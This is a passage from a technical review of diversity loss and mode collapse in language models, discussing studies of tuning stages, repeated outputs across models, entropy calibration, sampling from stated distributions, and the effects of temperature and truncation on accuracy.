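Karouzos and colleagues did this on six tasks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83.4% of the lost diversity was also missing among correct outputs. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP (short Python problems), and under 10% on HumanEval (another programming test). An equal fall in overall diversity could therefore be mostly harmful on one task and mostly beneficial on another.

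The HumanEval figure may be too reassuring because it relies on a measure of meaning designed for ordinary sentences, which may not distinguish well between two ways of writing a program. When Karouzos and colleagues instead compared the structure of the correct programs, they found that Think's were very similar to one another.

Random choice is a cleaner test because the correct distribution is known. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when the prompt called for a uniform choice, instruction-tuned models returned the same option more than 94% of the time. In some cases the favoured option's raw score was more than 14 nats ahead. Even at temperature 2, a 14-nat lead would make the favoured option about 1,100 times as likely as a given alternative. This is clearly mode collapse, since the other options were acceptable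 by definition, but it was measured only on a task that few people need a language model for.

Stories and advice have no such target, so the best substitute is a set of answers from people, or from the base model with incoherent answers removed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines mode collapse as outputs being more similar to one another than those in the target set. By that standard, some models' outputs are too diverse on some datasets, so an analyst shouldn't assume that every aligned model has collapsed.

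### Repetition within and across models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that individual models give repetitive answers to open-ended prompts, and that different models give similar answers. Reif and colleagues describe similar findings from NoveltyBench, another collection of open-ended prompts. If many models favour the same answer, switching between them will add less variety than you might expect from the number of models.

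The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* comes from asking 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. The paper describes the responses as forming two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this description against 2,150 responses from 43 models, shared by the original researchers. The river appeared in 90.2% of the responses and weaving in only 3.3%.

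Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the river appeared in 80.5% of responses. Some models offered several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that used only one, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, so they were more concentrated than if they had been split evenly between two comparisons, despite a tail of less common ones. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so this example overstates how concentrated metaphors are in general.

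A second dispute is over what counts as similar. *Artificial Hivemind* used a similarity score of 0.8 as a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8. The threshold looks stricter when compared with answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of only about 0.11.

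In the original study, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded the threshold, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. This is two to three times the rate for pairs of answers with different ideas, so some convergence remains after the correction. An analyst who uses a similarity score should first calculate it for a few dozen pairs that people have judged to be different, and use those scores to set the threshold.

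The evidence for convergence between models is weaker. For each prompt, the original study pooled 1,250 responses from 25 models and selected the 50 that were most alike, which came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the 50 would come from one model if the models' responses never overlapped, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The models therefore seem to overlap substantially, but nobody knows how 25 human writers would compare.

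The river example also lacks a human baseline, which matters because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but suspected that language models had written most of them. D K and Hatzel did compare model stories with human writing, and found that the model stories were more alike.

Matthews and Hamilton collected the largest sample of one kind of writing, 1.1 million poems. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had language models write 70,680 different prompts for the combinations. Each of the 16 models then wrote a poem for nearly every prompt. Even with such varied prompts, Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", whatever the topic.

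The models also reused a few rhymes often. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for between 30.7% and 49.8% of the pairs in each model's poems, compared with 11.9% in 1,442 published human poems. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap because the models' collections are larger. A larger collection contains more rare rhymes, so its top 1% includes more distinct pairs and tends to cover a larger share of the total. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model would make the comparison fairer.

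The distribution of rhymes had a long tail. Even when Matthews and Hamilton counted only rhymes within two lines of each other, each model produced between 9,817 and 20,077 distinct rhyming pairs. Changing the sampling or prompts might therefore make the rarer rhymes appear more often.

The poems are also evidence that the models haven't completely converged. For the same form and topic, two poems by one model shared more vocabulary than two poems by different models. Using several models would therefore add some variety, although all of them overused "light". But the study included only aligned models, not their base models, so it can't show that tuning caused the repetition.

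### Weighing the proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues' explanation that raters favour familiar text is plausible because even a mild preference can have a large effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that the preference persists when the answers are equally correct, and that collecting more ratings doesn't remove it.

The effect follows from the usual objective in RLHF, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is τ times the KL divergence between the two models. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the distribution that maximises this objective:

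P*(a) = P₀(a) × exp(V(a)/τ) / Z

Here P₀(a) is the starting model's probability of answer a, V(a) is the answer's reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose raters give familiar answers a bonus of α ln P₀(a). Among answers that are otherwise equally good, the formula becomes:

P*(a) ∝ P₀(a)^(1 + α/τ)

If two such answers start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and α/τ is 4, they end at 0.88 and 0.12, even though neither answer was better than the other. This is the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.2.

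This can explain losses during DPO and RLHF, but it can't by itself explain the losses during SFT, because SFT doesn't use preference pairs. SFT caused the larger loss in four of the five rows of the stage table. The preference could still have affected SFT indirectly if the SFT examples came from models that had already been through preference training.

Another proposed cause is the RL objective itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this. If one answer scores 1.00 and another 0.99, the model gets the highest average reward by always giving the first.

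*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes the opposite, that the model can't collapse completely, because under the formula above any answer that starts with some probability keeps some. This is correct but gives little protection in practice. With τ at 0.1, if one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 22,000, and the other might never appear.

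The formula also shows that answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, so with the penalty in place, the best solution loses variety only where the scores differ. A small bias in the scorer is enough to cause this loss, because with τ at 0.05, a difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 55 in favor of the higher-scoring answer.

The RL-Zero models provide some evidence against the objective as a general cause. They had no KL penalty, yet they kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Most of the 15 tasks were outside the areas where training had rewarded them, however. RL can still narrow a model where one strategy earns the reward reliably. On GSM8K, the RL stage of OLMo 3 Instruct removed 37% of the base model's diversity. (RL can also cause entropy collapse in the next-token distribution, which developers can counter during training.)

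Narrow fine-tuning data is the best explanation for large losses of diversity during SFT. A model trained to imitate two similar teachers will learn to answer as they do. In OLMo 3, Instruct's data was broader than Think's, and Instruct recovered some of the diversity that Think had lost. But the two datasets also differed in format and subject, so the number of teachers may not be the reason. The strongest test would be to fine-tune the same base model separately on equally large datasets, written by one, two and ten teachers in response to the same prompts.

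Broader data also didn't prevent the loss. Think finished with 38% of the base model's diversity and Instruct with 34%, though they lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when and how sharply diversity falls but not how low it ends up. They base this on two related lines of one 7-billion-parameter model, and later DPO on similar prompts may have made the two lines' final diversity similar.

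Yang and colleagues propose that tuning mostly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's outputs would be concentrated too. Their experiments on nudging a base model with such words support this. This explanation describes how the narrowing happens and is compatible with any of the causes above. No study has separated all three causes in one model, and the evidence suggests that their importance varies with the data and the order of training.

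### What each reading supports

| Reading | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model has a low BF, with no base model to compare | The model is concentrated on this prompt | Whether its sampled answers differ in meaning |
| Aligned BF is well below base BF at temperature 1 | Tuning or the chat template narrowed the distribution | The aligned model without its template |
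| BF falls most at one stage of training | That stage and its data narrowed this particular model | The same stage with different data |
| Entropy is low in the assistant's turn but not on web text | The narrowing depends on the role and the text | Entropy under the product's own system prompt |
| BF is high but the answers mean the same thing | The model varies its wording more than its content | The number of distinct meanings |
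| BF is low but a large sample contains rare alternatives | The model strongly prefers some answers but can give others | Whether the alternatives are any good |
| Perplexity is low and entropy within each text is high | Individual texts are predictable and use a varied vocabulary | Similarity between outputs |
| Overall diversity falls but correct answers stay varied | Tuning mainly removed mistakes | The same comparison on other tasks |
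| Acceptable answers are common in the base model but rare in the aligned one | Tuning caused mode collapse on this task | Which stage and data were responsible |
| Many models favour the same answer | The concentration isn't specific to one developer | How often people give that answer |

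## Deciding how much spread a task should have

Comparing a model with its base version shows what tuning changed, but not how varied the outputs should be. A branching factor (BF) of 1.2 may be too high for a tax calculation and far too low for a list of baby names. An operator needs a target to judge whether a concentration number is good or bad. Researchers have mainly used three: the spread of human text, a distribution stated in the prompt, and a single correct answer.

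### Human text as the target

Human writing is the natural target for a model that continues or imitates it. Nobody can measure the entropy of human text directly, because nobody knows its true probabilities. The usual substitute is log loss, the model's average surprise at text that people wrote, which is also the logarithm of its perplexity. A model is entropy calibrated when this equality holds:

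average surprise at its own text (entropy) = average surprise at human text (log loss)

The model's text tends to be incoherent when the entropy is higher than the log loss, and repetitive when it is lower.

The entropy of base models rises above their log loss as they write, and Cao and colleagues measured how quickly the average gap shrinks as models get larger. They fitted a power law in which the gap is proportional to model size raised to an exponent of about −0.05 for stories and Wikipedia passages and about −0.3 for code. A model ten times as large would have a gap about 11% smaller on text and 50% smaller on code. On text, the gap shrank somewhat faster with size in the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, than in the older ones, with exponents of about −0.13 against roughly zero. Cao and colleagues suspect that cleaner and less diverse data late in training made the difference, but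 most of the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

A model needs low log loss as well as good calibration. Suppose a model picks every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. Its entropy and its log loss on any text are both ln V, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it produces gibberish.

Cao and colleagues separately tested two common remedies for excess entropy: lowering the temperature from 1 to between 0.95 and 0.8, and using the instruction-tuned versions of the models. Both reduced entropy but raised log loss. In the largest models, instruction tuning reduced entropy too much.

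Distribution A from earlier (one token at 0.7 and three at 0.1) shows why sharpening has this drawback. If people choose their next word with these probabilities and the model matches them, its entropy and log loss are both 0.94 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the model gives the top word a probability of 0.94 and each of the others 0.02. Its entropy falls to 0.28, but its log loss rises to 1.23, because people still use the other three words 30% of the time and the model now gives them much less probability than that.

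Whether this loss of coverage matters depends on the task. Someone generating synthetic training data will lose rare but legitimate text. A company running a customer-service assistant doesn't need to cover the full range of human writing, so it shouldn't worry about a higher log loss on Wikipedia.

Cao and colleagues also prove that the cost is avoidable in principle. Their method adjusts each candidate token according to its future entropy, the total entropy of the text that would follow it:

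adjusted probability ∝ p^(1 + α) × exp(−α × future entropy)

Suppose two rare tokens are equally likely, but the text after the first has 200 nats of entropy and the text after the second has 250. With α at 0.05, the second token becomes about 12 times less likely than the first. Lowering the temperature would suppress both equally, including the one that leads to good text.

The proof assumes that someone can train predictors of future entropy that work well on new text. If so, the adjusted model is close to calibrated, and its log loss is no higher than before. But the procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. For 1,000-token outputs and a vocabulary of 128,000, that means 128 million predictors, each trained on data from repeated sampling. Cao and colleagues call it impractical, which seems fair. An approximation that looks only one step ahead takes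 much less computation, and Braverman and colleagues used one to adjust their LSTM.

### Comparing outputs with the training data

Another way to use human text as a target is to compare how much the content varies in a model's continuations and in the real continuations in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) did this for three families of open models. The training data usually contain only one continuation of a given opening, so they couldn't calculate the spread separately for each opening. Instead, they converted the texts to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent content. They then subtracted the entropy of the openings from the entropy of the opening–continuation pairs and took the exponential of the result.

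| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Model, sampled without truncation | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Model, top-p 0.9 | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Model, most likely token every time | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

The models' continuations were less varied than the training data in every case. The openings were only 3 to 5 tokens long, and the continuations 2 to 4. With 32-token openings and 64-token continuations, the shortfall for untruncated sampling was smaller, about 4% to 5%.

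The scores are not effective numbers of continuations for each opening. The model in the bottom row always takes the most likely token, so it has exactly one continuation per opening and its effective number should be 1, not 219. Much of the score must come from differences between openings that the embeddings don't fully separate. The ranking of the rows is still informative, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

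Wu and Farnia's result appears to contradict Cao and colleagues' finding that base models have too much entropy, and both studies included Pythia, but they measured different things. Cao and colleagues calculated uncertainty about the next token over continuations of up to 1,024 tokens, long enough for errors to accumulate. Wu and Farnia measured differences in content over at most 64 tokens. A model that chooses words erratically but keeps returning to the same subjects would produce both results. Calculating both measures on the same outputs would test this explanation.

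For now, an operator who wants human-like variety should check both. Wu and Farnia also found that raising the temperature until the conditional entropy matched wasn't enough, which is unsurprising because random errors also add entropy.

### Stated probabilities as the target

Some prompts specify the target exactly, for example by asking for numbers with given probabilities. Gu and colleagues used two such targets in the test described earlier. A finished list could come close to its target even when the model was nearly certain of each number.

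Gu and colleagues divide the models into two types. D-models ("deterministic"), which include Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-v3, put nearly all the probability on one token at each step. E-models ("exploratory"), which include Mistral-Small, Gemma-2 and GPT-4o, have next-token probabilities closer to the stated probabilities.

The table below converts their averages to total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when no outcome is possible under both.

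| Target | Models | Distance at each step | Distance of the finished list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number at 0.7, three at 0.1 | D-models | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| One number at 0.7, three at 0.1 | E-models | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| One number at 0.2, eight at 0.1 | D-models | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| One number at 0.2, eight at 0.1 | E-models | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The D-models' finished lists were further from the first target than the E-models' lists. They were slightly closer to the nearly flat target, even though the D-models' distance at each step was much larger.

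Gu and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that a D-model raises the probability of any number that has fallen behind its quota. The correlation between a number's shortfall and the change in its probability was below 0.1, so they suggest that D-models follow an overall plan for the list. The result isn't conclusive, because they tested for a gradual adjustment, and a model that is nearly certain at every step would have to jump from one number to another.

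The distinction matters most when an operator makes separate requests. Suppose a researcher wants 100 simulated customers, 70 of whom should choose the cheaper product. If one request asks for all 100 choices, the model can refer to what it has already written, and a D-model may do well. If the researcher sends 100 requests for one choice each, the model can't see its other choices. The split then depends only on the probability the model gives each product in a single response, and a D-model may choose the cheaper product all 100 times.

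The two types are better seen as ends of a range. On the nearly flat target, the per-step distance was 0.22 for Mistral-Small and 0.59 for Gemma-2, though both are E-models. Gemma-2 was much closer to Qwen-2.5, a D-model with a distance of 0.68.

### Whether the type of model matters in practice

Gu and colleagues then compared the models on programming and film recommendations. They concluded, on fairly weak evidence, that D-models suit tasks such as code, while E-models suit tasks with a fixed list of candidates.

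For programming, they used HumanEval and scored how much a model gains from extra attempts:

gain = exp(pass@5) − exp(pass@1)

Pass@5 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in five attempts, and pass@1 is the share it solves in one. The D-models had an average gain of 0.30 and the E-models 0.25, although the D-models' programs were more alike. The fourth D-model has no score because it rarely finished its answers. A high gain could simply mean that a model often fails the first time, since a model that solves nearly everything on its first attempt has little left to gain. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest gain, at 0.08.

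For recommendations, each model saw a user's history and up to 20 candidate films and had to recommend ten. The E-models averaged 0.34 on precision against 0.24 for the D-models, and 0.49 against 0.33 on a measure of how far the recommendations stayed within the candidate list. (The second measure probably has a maximum of 0.5, for ten valid picks from 20 candidates, so the E-models almost never strayed.)

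DeepSeek-v3 is again the exception among the D-models, with the best score of all eight models on both measures. The three D-models that did badly all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, but Gemma-2 did well with 9 billion, so size isn't a complete explanation either. An operator choosing a model for recommendations would learn more from checking how often it recommends items that aren't on the list than from measuring its concentration.

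### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents usually treat each call as one person's answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* finds that this fails because repeated calls return the same answer. The problem got worse with each stage of tuning. Asking the model once to describe the whole distribution of responses more than halved the error against human survey data, compared with combining the answers of simulated people.

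A similar gap appears even when the prompt gives the distribution. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to draw from biased coins and other standard distributions. For a coin with a 0.005 probability of heads, the model assigned heads a probability of 0.678.

Each model's score was its excess distance, which is its total variation distance from the target minus the distance expected from a perfect sampler, since even a perfect sampler misses by chance. For example, the number of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin differs from 50 by about four on average, a distance of 0.04. In five of six families of distributions, the model correctly identified the family and its parameters at least 90% of the time, yet its median excess distance was between 0.37 and 0.82. Larger models without special training did no better.

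Identifying the distribution was an easy test, however, because the prompt had already named the family and its parameters. When the model had to write out a probability for each outcome, those probabilities were about as wrong as its samples, with a median distance of 0.71. Asking for a description instead of samples is therefore not a safe fix for every model, and an operator should first test it on a distribution with known probabilities.

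Changing the temperature can't correct the coin's probabilities, because temperature never changes which option is more likely. It could bring the probability of heads down from 0.678 towards 0.5, but never below it. Even when Arabi and colleagues used the correct answer to choose the best temperature for each target, they removed only 19% of the excess distance.

They had more success with reinforcement learning. Their method generates 64 answers to the same prompt and rewards each one according to how rare its outcome is among the others:

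reward = 2 × (target probability − share of the other answers with the same outcome)

An outcome that should appear 30% of the time but makes up half of the other answers gets a reward of −0.4. Training cut the probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still eight times too high. On families of distributions the model had not trained on, training removed 36% of the excess distance.

The side effects depended on the training. In the main experiment, scores on general tests barely changed. A version trained on opinion surveys and draws of coloured balls removed 80% to 92% of the excess distance on new prompts of the same kinds, but its score on the MMLU exam questions fell by 2.1 points. Supervised training on the target probabilities caused larger drops of 10 points on MMLU and 23 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

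### When there is no reference distribution

An operator may want a distribution of preferences that nobody has surveyed. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open models to write out the probability that a given traveller would choose each of 300 US airports. It repeated each request up to 20 times and ran similar tests with restaurants and household products.

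Each model's answers were largely consistent across repetitions. In the airport test, about half of the pairs of repeated answers had the same five most likely destinations. The less likely destinations varied more, so a few repetitions are enough to identify a model's top destinations but not to describe the rest of its distribution.

Models disagreed widely, even within a family. Llama's 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models chose the same top destination for only 30% of the 20 traveller profiles, and never the same top five. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. Their figures clearly support this when one of the models is the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but switching between the two larger models changed the results about as much as changing the traveller's age did.

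The study had no human data to compare with, so it can't show which model is closest to real travellers, or whether any is close. Even if a model gives the same distribution on every request, that distribution may be particular to the model. When no survey exists, running several models at least shows how much the result depends on which model is used.

### One correct answer as the target

If a question has one correct answer, all of the probability should be on it, and BF can't show whether it is.

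In the earlier comparison of reasoning models on MMLU questions, Yang and colleagues also tested voting. They drew groups of 3, 8 or 16 answers from each model, took the most common answer in each group, and calculated how much the accuracy varied. The table shows these results alongside the single-answer deviations.

| Model | BF | 1 answer | 3 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
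| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.23 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 1.31 | 27.8 | 19.5 | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 | 27.1 | 20.9 | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 31.5 | 24.6 | 17.3 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.35 | 36.4 | 29.8 | 20.4 | 14.1 |

Voting reduces every deviation, but BF still tracks the deviation only among models of the same size. The smaller DeepSeek model is about as variable as the 70-billion-parameter base model, although the base model has a clearly higher BF. Yang and colleagues nevertheless call BF a strong predictor of the deviation.

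This can happen because BF mostly reflects how the reasoning is worded, and differently worded outputs may all reach the same answer or reach several different ones. The larger DeepSeek model's outputs evidently agree on an answer more often than the smaller one's.

The deviations are too large to describe a score over the whole test, so they must be averages over individual questions. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation for one answer is:

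100 × √(p × (1 − p))

This gives 50 points when p is 0.5, 30 when p is 0.9, and zero when p is either 1 or 0. A model that always gives the same wrong answer is therefore perfectly stable by this measure.

Instruction tuning made the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers more consistent but barely changed its accuracy. At the same sampling settings, the single-answer deviation fell from 27.8 for the base model to 16.4 for the tuned one, while accuracy went from 78.0% to 78.5%. The tuned model probably had more questions that it always got right and also more that it always got wrong, which would keep the average about the same. In the smaller models, accuracy rose as the deviation fell, from 54.0% for the base model to 63.0% for the instruction-tuned one and 66.3% for DeepSeek's.

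Voting has the same limitation. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the correct one 60% of the time. A majority vote over 15 answers is then correct 79% of the time. If the model picks the correct answer only 40% of the time, the vote is correct 21% of the time. Voting makes the result more consistent in both cases, but it improves accuracy only when the model already picks the correct answer more often than the wrong one.

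### Mistakes that a model repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if the model gives an equivalent answer at temperature 0 and in all 15 further samples. It draws those samples at temperature 0.5, which makes repetition more likely than at temperature 1. If a single token decides between a wrong answer with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2, the wrong answer would appear in all 15 samples about 4% of the time at temperature 1 but 40% of the time at 0.5. Sampling at a higher temperature would therefore show that some errors that look fixed are only strong preferences.

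Semantic entropy misses these mistakes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites work in which consistency-based detectors did worse than chance at catching them.

A second model is not always a good check, because models from different companies can make the same confident errors. The same paper describes a test in which models graded answers to 160 business and finance questions without seeing a reference solution. Their grades agreed with human experts' grades mainly on questions the grading models could answer correctly themselves.

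Consistency may be more useful for choosing a model than for checking its answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts. After adjusting for general medical knowledge, consistency was associated with differences between models in vulnerability to known medical mistakes, but it did not predict which concepts a given model would get wrong. An operator therefore still needs to measure accuracy on some questions with verified answers before treating low entropy as a good sign.

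### Matching the target to the task

A task with one correct answer can still benefit from variety in how the model reaches it. Suppose a model proves 20% of a set of theorems when it attempts each one once. If it has an independent 20% chance on each attempt at every theorem, ten attempts at each will prove about 89% of them. If it instead always succeeds on the same fifth of the theorems and always fails on the rest, ten attempts will still prove only 20%. Variety is valuable when a program or a person can check each proof and keep one that works. Without a checker, the operator has to pick one of ten conflicting attempts, and a model that concentrates on its best approach may be better.

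*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) defines which differences count as diversity for each type of task. For a math problem, the final answer should stay the same, but a different method may be helpful. Language models given these definitions rated diversity much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for a measure based on embeddings and 0.67 for one based on vocabulary.

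The paper also argues that more diversity need not mean lower quality, contrary to a common view, and that the measures of both should fit the task. This is right for many tasks. Ten different correct proofs are no worse than ten copies of one, but a measure that rewards any difference would also reward a wrong final answer for being different.

| Task | What should vary | Target | What to measure |
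|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question or calculation | Nothing except perhaps the wording | All probability on the correct answer | Accuracy, then agreement between final answers |
| Proof or program with a reliable checker | The approach | At least one success within the available attempts | Share of problems solved in that many attempts |
| One random draw per request | The outcome | The stated probabilities on every request | Distance from the target, compared with a perfect sampler |
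| A whole list of draws in one request | The items in the list | The stated frequencies in the finished list | Frequencies within each list, and whether repeated lists are identical |
| Simulated survey | The answers across respondents | The responses of real people | Distance from survey data, or disagreement between models if there are none |
| Recommendations from a shortlist | The choice between relevant items | Relevant items from the list | Precision and the share of items not on the list |
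| Continuing or imitating human text | Content and wording | Entropy equal to log loss, with log loss as low as possible | Both quantities at several positions, and variety of content |
| Stories, names or ideas for many users | The content | At least the variety of a good human set | Effective number of meanings among outputs of acceptable quality |

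## Changing the spread with temperature and truncation

Once an operator knows how much spread a task needs, the easiest way to move towards it is to change the sampling settings, since this doesn't require changing the model or the prompt. How much the settings can change the spread depends on the model's output distribution before they are applied.

### How temperature reshapes a distribution

Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

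pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

This is the same as dividing the model's raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities. At temperature 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability. For distribution A (one token at 0.7 and three at 0.1), the square roots are 0.837 for the top token and 0.316 for each of the others, which add up to 1.785. Dividing by that total gives 0.47 for the top token and 0.18 for each of the others. The effective number of options rises from 2.56 to 3.58, close to the maximum of 4.

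A more concentrated distribution changes less. If the top token has probability 0.99 and three others share the remaining 0.01, raising the temperature to 2 increases the effective number only from 1.07 to 1.79. The table shows the top token's probability for these two distributions and for a third, in which 10,000 tokens share the remaining 0.01.

| Temperature | 0.7, three others at 0.1 | 0.99, three others share the rest | 0.99, 10,000 others share the rest |
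|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.9998 | 0.999999 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1.3 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

Most deployed systems run at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0. Over that range, the top token's probability in the middle column barely changes, which is why temperature seems to have little effect on a concentrated model. But small changes add up over a long answer. If all 200 tokens of an answer came from the middle distribution, the chance of drawing something other than the top token at least once would be about 4% at temperature 0.6 and 87% at 1.0. Whether that matters to the answer depends on which token changes.

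In the last column, the effective number of options at temperature 1 is 1.16, hardly different from 1.07, and the top token is just as likely. But at temperature 2, the top token comes up less than a tenth of the time, because each of the 10,000 rare tokens gains a little and together they get most of the probability. A concentration number measured at one temperature therefore doesn't show how a model will behave at a higher one.

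### Whether aligned models ignore the settings

Yang and colleagues predicted that sampling settings have little effect on aligned models. They tested this by measuring accuracy on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU at two temperatures, with and without top-p truncation at 0.9.

| Model | 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 0.6, no truncation | 1.0, top-p 0.9 | 1.0, no truncation | Largest relative fall |
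|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0 | 53.5 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 31.5% |

The two 70-billion-parameter models fit the prediction well, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doesn't, because it lost a larger share of its accuracy than the bigger base model did. Yang and colleagues say the effect on aligned models is under 10%, but this is true of only two of the three, and the figure for one of those, the DeepSeek model, is 9.95%. Alignment did reduce the loss within each size, so the prediction is right about the direction but not the amount.

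The branching factor (BF) is a slightly better guide to how much accuracy a model loses than the label "aligned". At temperature 0.6, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 70-billion-parameter base model had the same BF, 1.31, and lost nearly the same share of their accuracy. But the DeepSeek model lost three times as much as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, even though its BF was lower (1.23 against 1.28).

In all five models, raising the temperature and removing truncation together lowered the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score fell by 1.5 points without truncation, 5.5 with a higher temperature, and 12.5 with both. We would expect this from the last column of the temperature table, because a higher temperature moves probability to tokens in the tail, and without truncation those tokens can appear in the text.

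### Models that break down at higher temperatures

In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) gave 13 open models 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question three times at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, without truncation.

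Six models lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro between 0.7 and 1.3:

| Model | MMLU-Pro at 0.7 | At 1.0 | At 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 38.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3 | 59.3 | 32.7 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7 | 36.0 | 27.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3 | 40.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0 | 42.7 | 27.3 |

The other seven (Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and three sizes of Qwen3) lost at most 10 points. All 13 models were instruction-tuned, so alignment doesn't guarantee stability. Llama-3.1-8B lost 10 points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, close to the 11 points that Yang and colleagues measured without truncation, which makes their exception seem less likely to be due to chance.

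The fragile models mostly stopped producing answers at all. The share of outputs that hit the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share with a wrong answer didn't rise. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B began a sensible calculation of a company's inventory and ended in a string of unrelated words. When its answers did reach a proper conclusion at 1.3, they were as accurate as its answers to the same questions at temperature 0. (Only 19 of 150 got that far.)

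This resembles the derailment that Braverman and colleagues described, in which one bad token leads to text the model can't recover from. A heavy tail of rare tokens could plausibly explain why some models derail sooner than others, but La Rosa didn't test the cause. Further training evidently matters, because Hermes-3 lost only half as much as Llama-3.1-8B even though both start from the same base model.

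Fifty questions are enough to detect a collapse but not a small change. Hermes-3 lost 11 points between 0.7 and 1.0 in one run and none in another. The MMLU-Pro questions were also all about business, though Llama-3.1-8B did even worse on a second set that covered every subject. La Rosa also switched off the models' longer reasoning mode, and a model that is stable for short answers may not be stable for long ones. Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro when it used this mode on 25 questions, compared with 3 on the main set without it.

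### When truncation helps

La Rosa also compared several ways of truncating, including min-p and top-nσ. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.05 and the top token's probability is 0.6, the cut-off is 0.03. Top-nσ keeps every token whose raw score is within n standard deviations of the highest.

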